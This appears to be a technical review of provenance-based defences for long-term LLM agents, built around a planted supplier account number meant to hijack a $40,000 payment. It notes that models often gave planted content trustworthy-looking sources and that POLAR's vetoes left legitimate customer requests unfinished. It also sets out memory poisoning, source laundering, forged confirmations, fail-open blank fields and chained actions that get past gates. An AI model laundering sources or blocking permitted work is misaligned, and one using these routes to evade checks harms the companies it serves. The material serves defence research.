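Labels have worked better at helping agents remember correctly. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents MEMIR, a memory system that separately stores word-for-word passages, cues such as names and dates, and claims that a model derives from the passages. Only claims count as facts, and each must link to at least one passage. A passage or cue found in a search reaches the answering model only through a claim connected to it.

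MEMIR's developers tested it on BEAM-100K and LoCoMo, two sets of questions about long conversations. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the memories and the answers, and another model graded the answers. On BEAM-100K, MEMIR scored 48.3 on average, compared with 40.7 for the best earlier system. Its score rose from 20.6 to 32.3 for resolving contradictions and from 25.0 to 37.5 for declining to answer when the evidence was missing. On LoCoMo, it led in three of the four categories. In the fourth, questions that combine several facts, it scored 70.2, compared with 74.8 for the best competitor.

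These gains would be useful in purchasing. If Harlow changed banks in April, the assistant's memory might contain both account numbers, and MEMIR's structure should help it pick the current one. Jin and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the system chose an updated time of 4 PM over an earlier plan for 3 PM. But 32.3 is still a low score for contradictions. MEMIR also changes how the agent searches and selects memories, so the labels don't account for all of the gains.

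Neither benchmark measures resistance to attack. MEMIR requires a claim to have a source but does not check whether that source has the authority to settle the matter. The false claim about Harlow would meet this requirement, because a web page that gives a fraudster's account number can be quoted word for word as the source.

### A check in three stages

A second model can also examine the action before it happens. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) introduces one such check, ProvenanceGuard. It looks for honest mistakes, where an agent misreads a request or fills a gap with an assumption. It examines only tools that change something outside the agent.

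ProvenanceGuard asks about each proposed action in three stages and blocks it at the first failure. It starts by checking whether the tool suits the task, which would catch an agent that sends $30 when the user asked it to request $30. It then checks whether the arguments have a traceable basis. For every parameter *p* with value *v* in the proposed arguments *a*, there must be a piece of evidence *e* from which the value follows:

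∀(*p*, *v*) ∈ *a*, ∃*e* ∈ *E*(*q*, *h*) : DerivedFrom(*p*, *v*, *e*).

Here *E*(*q*, *h*) is the evidence in the user's request *q* and in the history *h* of earlier tool calls and their results. The formula leaves out text that the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email. Finally, a model looks for other actions that would fit the request equally well. It doesn't see the proposed action, so that it won't just justify the agent's choice. If it finds more than one reasonable action, the agent has to ask the user.

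She and her colleagues ran the check with eleven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so their evidence is more recent than that from the labelling experiments. They used 148 agent runs that contained a mistake, mostly because the request left out necessary information. Asking a model a single general question missed 44.3% of the mistakes, a single prompt that asked for the supporting evidence missed 14.7%, and ProvenanceGuard missed 2.1%.

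On a second benchmark of office tasks, ProvenanceGuard still missed 18.7% of 62 faulty runs, but the general question missed 32.4%. ProvenanceGuard also interrupted fewer successful runs (13.0%, compared with 31.2%). Asking a model for specific evidence therefore works much better than asking whether an action seems right.

In the Harlow case, ProvenanceGuard could catch an account number that the agent had invented or miscopied. If the history contained two different numbers for Harlow, the last stage should detect that two payments were possible and block both. But a single number from a web page would pass, because any earlier tool result counts as evidence. Long-term memory could be added to the context, as She and colleagues suggest, but without a limit on which memories may support a payment, that would only give a planted number another way to pass.

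### A trained controller

Unlike ProvenanceGuard, *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between details an agent may take from a document and decisions only the user can make. In its example, a user wants account B paid, but the invoice contains a line redirecting the money to account C. The agent may take the amount from the invoice, but only the user can decide who gets paid.

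PROVISO is a small neural network that sits between the agent and its tools. It receives trusted material, outside material, the proposed action and an alternative, which may be a refusal or another way to continue the task. Software converts each piece of text into a list of numbers *z* and adds a learned marker *e* for its role *r*:

*m* = *Wz* + *b* + *eᵣ*,

where *W* and *b* are also learned. Two identical sentences, one from the user and one from a web page, therefore enter the network as different inputs. An attacker who writes "the user approved this" on the page can't change the marker, which is an advantage over a label inside ordinary text.

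The network estimates the value of each action, subtracts an offset chosen on development data, and selects the action with the higher result. When the alternative is a refusal, the network estimates the probability that the proposed action is unsafe and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. In the invoice example, a controller that could only block actions would leave the bill unpaid, but PROVISO compares two actions, so it can choose a payment to account B if the agent offers one.

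Yan and colleagues tested PROVISO on malicious add-on packages, harmful requests, unsafe tool calls and instructions hidden in tool results. No competing defence beat it on both security and usefulness in any of the four tasks. PROVISO's F1 score, which combines the share of dangerous items caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 13.84 points higher than the strongest competitor's for packages and 7.07 points higher for tool calls.

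PROVISO learns from examples how provenance should affect a decision, and has no fixed rule that a recipient must come from the user. Each use needs its own training data, and a new kind of fraud may not resemble any of the examples. Its estimated probability of danger also has the same weakness as any other confidence score when $40,000 is at stake.

The roles also have to be correct before they reach the network. Yan and colleagues treat anything the agent writes after reading outside material as outside material too. PROVISO could apply that principle in May to an account number saved in March only if the memory record had kept the number's source.

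### Where labels are enough

A wrong label can do more harm than a missing one. In one test, Liao and colleagues kept a rival statement's content the same but labeled it either with its original weak source or as a trusted, current record. The trusted label raised the share of decisions that departed from the original answer from 3.2% to 29.1% for Qwen3-4B and from 10.4% to 36.5% for Mistral. Following the record could be correct if it really were trusted and current, but if laundering had produced the label, the model would be following the attacker. A company that shows labels to a model therefore needs the platform to write them, just as it would for a gate.

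If the labels are accurate, the assistant can reasonably use them to choose between two account numbers for a draft payment, or to tell an employee that a number came from a web page and needs checking. In both cases a person sees the result before money moves. The instruction should name the sources allowed for each kind of decision, because "don't rely on weak sources" is open to interpretation. Even people disagree about this. When three outside annotators relabelled part of Liao and colleagues' data, their consensus matched the original labels only 78.9% of the time.

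The company shouldn't rely on a label in the prompt to stop the transfer, especially when the labelled number is the only one the assistant has. Software outside the model has to read the source and be able to refuse the payment, whatever the model proposes.

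## The check before an irreversible action

Before allowing a payment, a gate has to classify the action, find the memories that supplied its details, and check whether those memories have the authority the action requires. PPMF does all of this without a language model.

### Classifying the action

PPMF sets a minimum source level for each of its five classes of action.

| Class | Examples | Minimum source level |
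|---|---|---|
| READ | Searching, inspecting a page | EXTERNAL |
| NAV | Opening a saved workflow or an account page | USERHISTORY |
| EFFECT | Posting, sending an email, deleting a file | USER_CONFIRMED |
| PURCHASE | Checkout, booking, payment | USER_CONFIRMED |
| CREDENTIAL | Changing a password or secret | USER_CONFIRMED |

The last three classes require the same source level, so misclassifying a payment as an email would do no harm, but any web page could authorize a payment misclassified as a search. The scheme is also coarse, since an email about lunch must meet the same requirement as a $40,000 transfer.

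Xu and colleagues assign the class from the tool's name and its declared side effects. This works for a tool that does only one thing, but a payment tool might save a draft or send money. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) therefore classifies each call together with its arguments. Its scale runs from R0, which includes read-only calls, to R4, which includes anything sent to outsiders and any call the software doesn't recognize. Each tool starts in the class of its broadest effect, and a rule can lower a call's class only if the arguments match a narrow form that the rule's author considers safer. A database command that starts with SELECT, the usual word for reading data, doesn't automatically qualify, because it can call a function that changes something.

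Whether an action is reversible also depends on the circumstances. Waghmare and Sufi count an action as exactly reversible only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, whoever took the action can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. The $40,000 transfer fails the last two conditions, because the company needs the bank's help to get the money back and the recipient already has it.

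Actions can also become harder to undo over time. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a file from a saved copy, they undid the agent's edit but also erased someone else's later changes. Similarly, a company may be able to cancel a scheduled transfer only until the bank sends it. In *MemTX*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a memory system with a gate in front of irreversible tools, but they classify each tool in advance. They acknowledge that this leaves out cases such as a refund that becomes final when it settles.

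Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, check the current state before each call. Their software looks for a sequence of steps *π* that would undo the call, gives each step *u* a score *φ*(*u*) between 0 and 1, and scores the whole sequence by its weakest step:

*φ*(*π*) = min { *φ*(*u*) : *u* ∈ *π* }.

A step that restores the earlier state exactly can score 1, one that leaves a cancellation fee scores less, and an irreversible effect scores 0. The main version of POLAR vetoes a call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80.

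This score measures whether someone could undo an action, regardless of whether the user wants it. On simulated customer-service tasks, POLAR raised the average task score in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and subject area. It helped four of the six models with airline bookings, by 0.11 to 0.18 points. With retail orders, five of the six did worse, and one model's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. One likely reason is that customers often ask for actions that can't be fully undone, and a veto leaves those requests unfinished. Kang and colleagues also caution that the task score doesn't measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

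Asking the user instead of refusing would avoid some of this, but it interrupts a lot of ordinary work. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless agent runs and found that asking before every change would have caused 1,895 interruptions. A gate that checks only an action's class has to treat all transfers alike, including those to accounts the finance manager has already approved.

### Who assigns the class

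One option is to rely on labels from the tool's supplier. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets suppliers mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but warns against relying on these hints unless they come from a trusted source. Waghmare and Sufi compared such hints with their own labels for 481 tools and found differences for 118. If a gate required approval from class R2 upward, 20 tools would need approval under the researchers' labels but not under the hints, and 41 would need it under the hints but not under the researchers' labels.

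The researchers' labels may also be wrong. They drafted the labels with AI assistance, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of them, only 75 of Sufi's ratings matched the draft and 67 were stricter. This wasn't an independent check, because Sufi mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed, but it suggests that the classes depend heavily on interpretation. Some disagreements were about who could carry out the recovery, or whether an outsider might have noticed the change.

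The company knows more about these questions than a supplier does, because the answers depend on its own backups, permissions and arrangement with its bank. The company should classify by hand the tools that can move money, delete data or send messages, and put any unrecognized call in the strictest class. The model shouldn't choose the class, for the same reason that it shouldn't set a memory's trust level.

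### Finding the memories behind an argument

The next step is to find where the consequential arguments came from. These are mainly the account number and the amount for a payment. They include the recipient for an email and the file path for a deletion.

PPMF starts with any memory records that the proposed call cites. If there are none, it puts each relevant argument into a standard form, for instance by removing the spaces from an account number, and looks for records with the same value. A nickname such as "Harlow's usual account" counts as a match only if the platform can resolve it to a particular account. If several records match, PPMF keeps them all and uses the lowest source level. If the match is partial, ambiguous or missing, it treats every memory the agent has retrieved as possible support.

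The model could cite a record that has nothing to do with the payment, so software should confirm that the cited record contains the account number.

*PACE* (2026), a design for controlling tool calls, adds two useful precautions. It freezes the proposed call before checking it, so the account number can't change between the check and the transfer. It also tracks the origin of each argument separately, much as PPMF does for the claims within a memory.

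### The gate in pseudocode

The pseudocode below combines PPMF's rules with the frozen call and separate arguments from *PACE*.

```
check(call, retrieved_memories):
    freeze the call
    class = risk class for this tool, arguments and circumstances
            (strictest class if unknown)
    required = minimum source level for class

    for each consequential argument v:
        if the user gave v in the current request:
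            continue

        S = cited memories that contain v
        if S is empty:
            S = all memories whose recorded value matches v
        if the match is partial, ambiguous or missing:
            S = all retrieved memories

        if a valid confirmation covers this user, v, class and scope:
            level = USER_CONFIRMED
        else:
            level = lowest source level in S,
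                    ignoring confirmations of other values

        if level < required:
            return ASK if someone can approve the call, otherwise REFUSE

    return ALLOW
```

Suppose the finance manager asks the assistant on 20 May to pay Harlow's $40,000 invoice, and the assistant takes the account number from memory. The table shows two runs of the check. In the first, the remembered number came from a web page. In the second, the finance manager had confirmed it on 14 May for payments of up to $40,000.

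| Step | Number from a web page | Number the user confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed call | Pay $40,000 to the account ending 4417 | Pay $40,000 to the account ending 4417 |
| Class | PURCHASE | PURCHASE |
| Required level | USER_CONFIRMED | USER_CONFIRMED |
| Source of the amount | Current request | Current request |
| Memory with the account number | Record of the web page | Record with the confirmation |
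| Level of support | EXTERNAL | USER_CONFIRMED |
| Result | Ask | Allow |

If a clerk had asked for the payment instead, the second run would also end with the agent asking a question, because PPMF ties a confirmation to the person who gave it.

The gate's approval request should show where the account number came from. "Pay the account ending in 4417, using a number from a web page?" is much better than "Pay Harlow?"

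### Why an unrelated confirmation doesn't count

Suppose the assistant's memory also contains a payment account for another supplier, Marsh Paper, and the finance manager confirmed that account in April. A search for supplier payments might retrieve the Marsh record together with the web page's record for Harlow. If the gate only checked whether some retrieved memory had a confirmation, the Marsh confirmation would allow $40,000 to go to the account from the web page. A fraudster wouldn't have to forge a confirmation, because most companies have already confirmed a payment to someone.

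Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in MemTX. At its highest risk setting, the gate requires at least one available record marked "action-safe", but doesn't require the action's inputs to come from that record. In PPMF, the Marsh confirmation doesn't help because it covers a different account. A confirmation of Harlow's delivery address wouldn't help either, although it concerns the right supplier.

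Xu and colleagues tested this with ten attacks in which an unrelated confirmed memory was available and ten legitimate actions with matching confirmations. PPMF stopped all the attacks and allowed all the legitimate actions. The results were the same in four other sets of twenty cases, which covered conflicting records for one target, nicknames, partial matches and missing citations. These tests of the matching rules were small, and the researchers wrote the cases for them.

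### Louck's rule

PPMF requires a payment to have sufficient support, whereas Louck's algorithm allows an action without such support unless it finds an untrusted memory that pushed the agent toward the value it chose. If it finds one, the action needs either two independent trusted sources for the value or a fresh authorization from the user.

The two rules often give different results. The table covers cases where the account number came from memory or from the model and appears in no other record.

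| Where the account number came from | PPMF | Louck |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | Hold | Hold |
| Accounting system | Hold | Allow |
| Employee in an earlier session | Hold | Allow |
| Model's own mistake, with no matching memory | Hold | Allow |
| Web page, with the user's approval for this payment | Allow | Allow |

Louck's rule would interrupt the company less often, because most of its account numbers presumably come from the accounting system. But the fourth row shows a serious weakness for large payments. If the model swaps two digits, no untrusted memory caused the error, so the algorithm lets the transfer through. Louck set out to address deliberate poisoning, which doesn't include this kind of error. A company that used the algorithm would need a separate check of the account number against a known record.

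Louck tested the rule on an agent that looked up information over several turns before acting. Without a defence, the agent fetched a planted value and acted on it in 61.7% of 128 runs, and with the rule it never did. Louck also reproduced four published memory attacks, which succeeded 38.2% of the time without a defence and in none of 1,152 attempts with the rule.

The hard part in practice is identifying which memory the value came from. In some of Louck's tests, software did this by comparing text, but he acknowledges that an attacker could evade the comparison by disguising the value. It would be more reliable to attach the source label to the value so that they move together from one tool to the next.

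### CaMeL and FIDES

Two earlier systems, CaMeL and FIDES, do this within a single session. In CaMeL, the user's request determines which tools run, and outside text can only supply values for them. Wang and colleagues list CaMeL as peer-reviewed work and FIDES as a preprint.

FIDES comes from Microsoft researchers, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. It labels each piece of data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and anything derived from a mixture of the two is untrusted. A basic policy allows a consequential tool call only if the decision to make the call and all its arguments are trusted:

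*ℓ*(call) ⊔ *ℓ*(*a*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ *ℓ*(*aₙ*) = T.

Here *ℓ* is a label, *a*₁ to *aₙ* are the arguments, and ⊔ combines labels, giving U if any of them is U.

If the planning model read an untrusted web page directly, everything it did afterwards would be untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing the page outside the conversation and showing the model only a placeholder. The model can pass the placeholder to a tool without reading the page, and software fills in the content just before the call. The decision to send a message can therefore stay trusted even if the message contains untrusted text. The company could allow untrusted text in the body of an email but require a trusted recipient. For a payment, it could require a trusted account number, and FIDES would then block a payment that used the number from the web page.

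Sometimes the agent needs information from the hidden text before it can continue. FIDES can have a second model, which has no tools, read the text and return a restricted answer such as yes or no. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy might accept such an answer even for consequential actions, because an attacker can influence only one bit. That is reasonable for sorting email but would be a poor way to decide whether to release $40,000, since a single false "yes" could release the money.

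With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo. It also completed more tasks on average than a basic planner, 8% more with GPT-4o and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. Without the policies, some attacks succeeded against every planner, including FIDES. The check before the tool call therefore provides the security, and the placeholders mainly help the agent remain useful under strict rules.

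Memory makes this harder because the agent saves the account number in March and retrieves it in a later session in May. If the store keeps only the sentence, FIDES has to label the number by the tool that retrieves it. The web page's number would become trusted data if FIDES treated the memory store as a trusted company database, but treating everything from memory as untrusted would also block the confirmed number. The store therefore has to save the label and return it with the number.

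The formal model by Costa and colleagues allows for this because it labels stored data as well as messages. But neither Xu and colleagues nor Louck ran the actual software with long-term memory. Louck's simplified version treated all memory as clean, so its results don't show how FIDES would perform with saved labels.

### PPMF's results

Xu and colleagues compared PPMF with an undefended agent and with a gate that used the same risk classes but had no reliable source records. The table shows how many attacks and legitimate actions went through. Qwen2.5-14B wrote the memories in the first three tests, and Mistral-7B wrote them in the last.

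| Test | Attacks, no defence | Legitimate, no defence | Attacks, gate without sources | Legitimate, gate without sources | Attacks, PPMF | Legitimate, PPMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented cases | 28 of 30 | 12 of 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 of 12 |
| Invented cases with disguised attacks | 28 of 30 | 12 of 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 of 12 |
| AgentDojo | 47 of 96 | 1 of 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 of 24 |
| Local web server | 18 of 20 | 5 of 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 of 5 |

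The gate without source records stopped every attack by refusing every irreversible action. It required a confirmation for each one and could not find any. Classifying actions is therefore not enough to make a gate useful.

In the AgentDojo row, legitimate successes rose from 1 of 24 to 24 of 24. The gate can't have caused this increase, because a gate can only remove actions. PPMF also changes how the agent writes its memories, which presumably accounts for the improvement. Only the other rows are much help in judging whether the gate itself preserves legitimate work, and they contain very few cases. With twelve successes out of twelve, the true rate of wrongful refusals could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. With five out of five, it could be as high as 45%.

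The perfect scores are also less surprising because every legitimate high-risk action in these tests had a recorded confirmation and none of the attacks did. A gate that checks for confirmations should separate the two perfectly if the software works. The tests show that PPMF can find and match the right records, but they don't measure how often a real company's records would be complete.

No attack succeeded in the larger tests, which used 629 cases built from recorded agent runs. This gives a tighter limit, putting the true success rate below about 0.5% for attacks of that kind. At a rate of 0.5%, attacks on a $40,000 invoice would still cause an average loss of $200 per attempt. In the same set, PPMF allowed 99% of legitimate actions when the agent retrieved twenty memories but 79% when it retrieved ten, because the confirmed record was often missing from the ten. Searching the whole store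 for the exact account number would probably prevent many of these refusals.

The check takes almost no time. In a test with a working memory store, PPMF increased the average time by 0.147 milliseconds, from 0.893 without a defence to 1.040. Louck measured 1.3 microseconds for his decision rule, compared with about two seconds for asking a language model to judge a memory. Waiting for an employee to answer a question takes far longer than any of these.

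### What the gate can miss

An action with the wrong risk label can bypass the whole check. When Xu and colleagues changed 10% of the risk labels to read-only, 11.2% of attacks succeeded, so mislabelled attacks seem to have succeeded almost every time. The company should test its payment tools directly, including with unusual settings, because a tool's name may not describe everything it can do.

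Several actions that look harmless can also combine to cause harm. Suppose the assistant may edit a supplier spreadsheet without approval, and a separate program pays invoices from that spreadsheet every night. A planted account number could then lead to a transfer without the assistant calling the payment tool. Xu and colleagues say that their evaluation doesn't fully cover such chains.

A gate can catch some harmful actions by tracking what the agent has read during the session. For example, an agent might read a customer list and then leak it by putting the names in the address of a web page it visits. Once an agent has read data in the session, Waghmare and Sufi assign the strictest class to any call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. In their replay, this rule would have held the harmful action in all 29 attacks that they could link to a particular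 action, compared with 18 for the simple rule of asking before every change. It added only nine interruptions across the 1,209 harmless runs. All eleven additional catches depended on treating a web visit as a possible leak. The replay can't show what the agents would have done after an interruption.

Outside text can influence the decision to act without supplying any of the tool call's arguments. For example, a web page might falsely claim that Harlow stops deliveries to customers who pay late. The assistant could then pay a disputed invoice immediately, and a check of the arguments would find nothing wrong because the finance manager had confirmed the account and the amount. FIDES can catch some cases like this because it labels the decision to call a tool as well as the arguments. However, its formal guarantee covers only direct flows of data, not indirect effects through the choice and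 order of actions.

The gate also doesn't affect answers that don't lead to a tool call. If an employee asks for Harlow's bank details, the assistant can give her the number from the web page, and she can enter it on the bank's website herself. Louck found that planted memories still often biased answers under every defence he tested, including his own. His system shows the source of an untrusted memory with the answer, which gives the employee a reason to phone Harlow but can't stop her from sending the money.

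## Optional and required source fields

A gate can check a memory's source against an action's requirements only if the record includes the source. Some records won't, because the software may have saved the fact before the field existed, an email connection may not report who sent a message, or a model may have dropped the source while rewriting the record. The company has to decide in advance how the gate handles these records, because a poor choice can make an otherwise strict rule ineffective.

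### A rule that ignores blanks

Suppose the company wants its assistant never to delete anything on the word of an untrusted source. A developer might write the rule like this:

```
if source == "untrusted":
    refuse the deletion
```

If the source field is optional, an attacker can get around a rule that blocks deletions based on "untrusted" memories by using a route that saves text without a source, with no need to forge a label. Suppose a stranger's email says "Harlow's 2023 contracts are duplicates and can go," and the software saves that sentence to the assistant's memory with the source left blank. The rule only checks for "untrusted", so it doesn't apply, and the assistant deletes the contracts.

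Naming the acceptable source instead of the unacceptable one closes the gap:

```
if source != "confirmed by user":
    refuse the deletion
```

Now a blank, a misspelled label, or a new label the developer didn't foresee all fail. The first version is fail-open, meaning it allows the action when information is missing, while the second is fail-closed, meaning it refuses.

A setting in OpenClaw, the open-source agent, works like the first version, though it controls what the agent remembers rather than what it may delete. According to OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion*, an operator can stop the agent from building memories out of Gmail sessions, but the rule doesn't match sessions that lack a source field. Archived sessions no longer have that field, so if the operator later imports old conversations by hand, archived Gmail sessions can enter memory despite the rule unless the operator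 has excluded each one by its ID.

Louck tested how well a gate works without source labels by removing the labels and leaving the rest of his system running. Blatant attacks then succeeded 44% of the time, disguised attacks 28%, and attacks with forged approvals 22%. These rates were the same as with no defence.

### Four ways to treat a missing source

| Design | If a new record has no source | If an irreversible action depends on that record |
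|---|---|---|
| Optional, fail-open | The store saves it with a blank | The gate allows the action |
| Optional, fail-closed | The store saves it with a blank | The gate refuses or asks |
| Required at writing | The store rejects it | The case can't arise |
| Required, with "unknown" allowed | The platform enters "unknown" | The gate refuses or asks |

An optional source field with a fail-closed gate and a required field that accepts "unknown" lead to the same decisions about payments and deletions, but the required field makes missing sources easier to investigate. A blank in an optional field might mean that the source could not be established, that a connection failed or that a programmer forgot the field. If the platform must enter "unknown" when it has no source, any remaining blank is a fault that the company can search for. Recording a reason with "unknown", such as "email connection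 reported no sender", makes the entry more useful. If 60 records share that reason, repairing one connection will prevent many more records with unknown sources.

Infantado and Leroux make a similar distinction for reviews. In their format, a memory can be "unverified", "corroborated", "disputed" or "rejected", so readers can tell a record that nobody has reviewed from one that failed a review.

An "unknown" value doesn't protect anything by itself, because the first version of the deletion rule would let it through, as it does a blank.

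Rejecting incomplete records keeps the store tidy but loses facts, including useful warnings. Suppose an email says that Harlow has closed the account ending 4417, and the software can't identify the sender. The company wouldn't want to pay anyone based on that email, but it would want the assistant to remember the warning and ask before using the account.

### False entries in a required field

If the store rejects records without a source, somebody will be tempted to make one up. A developer whose program keeps failing can quickly fix it by entering a default, and "user" is convenient because every later check accepts it. A language model that has to complete the field is also likely to pick a permitted value even without evidence. The models that Xu and colleagues tested usually gave planted content a more trustworthy-looking source, even though they weren't required to name one.

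Like a laundered source, a field wrongly set to "user" is worse than a blank one, because it passes checks that would hold a payment if the field were blank. It is also harder to find, because an employee can search the store for blank fields and investigate them, but a search can't distinguish a false "user" from a correct one.

A third-party add-on for OpenClaw saves incoming messages under the fixed name "assistant-shrimp-main" when nobody has configured an identity, according to a security review in ClawHub's *OpenClaw Memory System*. The reviewers warned that this could mix different users' memories, and recommended saving nothing until someone sets an identity. The name identifies whose memory it is rather than where a fact came from, but a default source would cause the same kind of confusion.

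OpenClaw had a subtler version of the problem. In July 2026, OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* listed as a known limit that anything the assistant wrote after reading a web page took the class of whoever had sent the request. If the owner asked for Harlow's account number and the assistant copied it from a web page, the answer took the owner's class instead of the page's, so the field was filled in but wrong. OpenClaw now treats every message the assistant writes after a tool returns content from the network as untrusted for the rest of that turn. This rule will sometimes downgrade a message that had nothing to do with the web page, but that mistake does much less harm.

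In OpenClaw's plan for tracking sources, the database column for a memory's origin allows only "owner", "agent", "untrusted" and "system". In SQL, the language of most databases, such a list doesn't keep blanks out, because the check passes when the value is missing, so the column also has a separate rule that forbids them. None of the four values means "unknown". The software classes outside content of undetermined origin as "untrusted" and the agent's own routine text as "system", and it never defaults to "owner". This is safe, but nobody can later tell a known web page from a source that the software failed to identify.

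### 1,000 remembered payees

Suppose the assistant stores bank accounts for 1,000 suppliers, and the company pays each supplier $40,000 once. In 800 of the records, the source is accurate and good enough to authorize a payment. The other 200 have no source. A fraudster planted ten of these, and the remaining 190 are correct. When the gate holds a payment, an employee phones the supplier. The call costs $5 and always detects the error if the account is wrong.

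| Design | Wrong payments | Confirmations by phone |
|---|---|---|
| Optional, fail-open | 10 | 0 |
| Optional, fail-closed | 0 | 200 |
| Required, and the store rejects incomplete records | 0 | 200 |
| Required, but software fills the gaps with "user" | 10 | 0 |
| Required, with "unknown" allowed | 0 | 200 |

The fail-open design saves $1,000 in phone calls but loses $400,000 to wrong payments. It would break even if each wrong payment cost only $100, so acting on a blank source field can be reasonable when the action is cheap to reverse.

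Rejecting incomplete records leads to the same number of calls, but each call takes longer because the assistant has no account number for the employee to check. The employee has to get the number from the supplier instead.

A real company would probably fall between these rows. If software enters a false "user" as the source for a fraction *f* of the 200 records, the company can expect 10*f* wrong payments and 200(1 − *f*) confirmations. If *f* is one half, it saves $500 in calls and sends $200,000 to the fraudster. The required field would look like a partial success, because the company would see fewer interruptions and fewer blanks in the store.

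Better records can reduce the number of calls without this danger. Developers have more reason to find out where facts come from when the source field is required than when it is optional. If they trace 150 of the 190 correct accounts to the company's accounting system, only 50 calls remain. The company also has to save the result of each call. Otherwise, with monthly payments, the same 200 suppliers would need 2,400 calls a year.

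The number of planted records also depends on which rule is used. Under a fail-open rule, a missing source helps the fraudster, so he will look for ways to write to memory without recording one. He gains nothing from doing this if the rule is fail-closed.

### Missing and false labels in PPMF

Xu and colleagues tested PPMF on 726 cases built from recorded agent runs, of which 629 were attacks and 97 were legitimate actions that the user had confirmed. In some runs they deleted part of the platform's records, and in others they falsified the records. PPMF treats a missing source as UNKNOWN, a missing confirmation as no confirmation, and a missing risk label as the most restrictive one.

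| Change to the records | Attack success | Legitimate success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 10% of sources missing | 0.000 | 0.887 |
| 20% of sources missing | 0.000 | 0.814 |
| 20% of confirmations missing | 0.000 | 0.784 |
| 10% of sources, confirmations and risk labels missing | 0.000 | 0.825 |
| 10% of sources falsely labelled as user history | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 10% of confirmations forged | 0.088 | 1.000 |
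| 10% of risk labels lowered to read-only | 0.112 | 1.000 |

Missing records never let an attack through, but they blocked legitimate actions almost in proportion to how many records were missing. With 20% of the sources missing, PPMF refused about 18 of the 97 legitimate actions. When each of the three fields was missing 10% of the time, it refused 17.5% of them, close to the 19% expected if only two of the fields mattered. The risk label probably had little effect because these actions already needed a confirmation, and the most restrictive label added no further requirement.

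False records had the opposite effect. About 55 of the 629 attacks got through with forged confirmations, and about 70 with lowered risk labels, while every legitimate action still succeeded. Because legitimate work isn't interrupted, false records are hard to notice. Employees complain when the assistant refuses to pay a supplier they have approved, but a forged approval draws no complaints until money is missing.

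The false "user history" labels did no damage only because PPMF requires more than user history for a payment, an email or a deletion. A gate that accepted an employee's earlier statement as grounds for a payment would presumably have let through roughly one attack in ten, the same rate as with the forged confirmations. Even in PPMF, user history is enough to open a saved workflow, so a false label could still send the agent to the wrong page.

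These rates describe random faults. A fraudster who could forge confirmations wouldn't limit himself to a random tenth of his attempts, so 8.8% is a poor guide to the effect of a deliberate attack on the records. Xu and colleagues exclude such attacks from their guarantee. Real gaps aren't random either. If one email connection stops reporting senders, the records of all supplier bank details sent by email may lose their source at once, while the rest of the store is unaffected.

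Xu and colleagues recommend saving a memory and its source in a single step, so that neither can exist without the other, and rejecting summaries that lack source identifiers. They would therefore combine a required field, which reduces the number of missing sources, with a fail-closed gate, which limits the harm from those that remain. In a separate test of 50 actions that lacked sufficient support, PPMF refused each, then allowed it after one confirmation. They didn't measure how carefully people would answer daily confirmation requests.

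### Louck's comparison of two defaults

Louck tested fail-open and fail-closed policies with three models, on systems that follow a memory's links back to its sources. When those links don't show clearly where a memory came from, a fail-open (default-allow) policy permits the action. Louck represents MemLineage with this policy. A fail-closed (default-deny) policy permits the action only if a link leads clearly to a trusted source.

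| Test | Default-allow | Default-deny | Louck's origin labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attacks through the agent's summary | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Attacks through a trusted tool | 74% | 74% | 0% |
| Attacks through false agreement | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Legitimate actions allowed, clear source | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Legitimate actions allowed, unclear source | 100% | 0% | 100% |

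The default-allow policy fails when a summary loses its link to a web page. The default-deny policy stops attacks that exploit this, but also every legitimate action whose source is unclear. Neither policy helps when a tool the company trusts returns a fraudster's text, because the text is still linked to that tool and the default never applies. A source field falsely set to "user" gets past a fail-closed gate in the same way.

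Louck's system, shown in the last column, avoids this choice by assuming that a monitor labels every record with its true origin when the agent saves it. The label is based on an authenticated channel, such as a user's login or a tool's signed response, and anything that arrives by another route counts as untrusted. Louck's system therefore has a correct label even for the legitimate actions whose source is "unclear" under the other two policies. The comparison shows that reliable labels are worth having, but it doesn't show what to do without them.

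Louck's rule could even be fail-open in a store with blank source fields, because it allows a payment unless a memory behind the account number is marked "untrusted". If the company applied it to the 200 payees and left the blanks unchanged, the rule would allow payments to all ten planted accounts. To prevent this, the company would first have to change every blank to "untrusted".

### What existing designs do about a missing source

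*DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) describes one of the stricter designs. The benchmark tests whether coding agents make good use of what happened in earlier sessions, and Singh built a memory system to test on it. Each derived memory must have content, a type, a source and a reason it was written. The source must point to at least one original, such as a command's output or a person's feedback. If the support is insufficient, the system marks the memory "requires review", and a check at retrieval keeps it from the agent.

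Singh planned a comparison with this source check switched off but didn't run it, so the check's effect is unknown. He did test the agent without any of the retrieval checks, which also cover matters such as age and scope. It passed 72 of 180 tasks, compared with 80 when the checks were in place. Singh presents this difference as descriptive only, and it could easily be due to chance. The experiment also can't show that the checks prevent harm, because the rate of harmful memories was zero in every version. The tasks involved outdated facts and misapplied feedback, but no fraudster.

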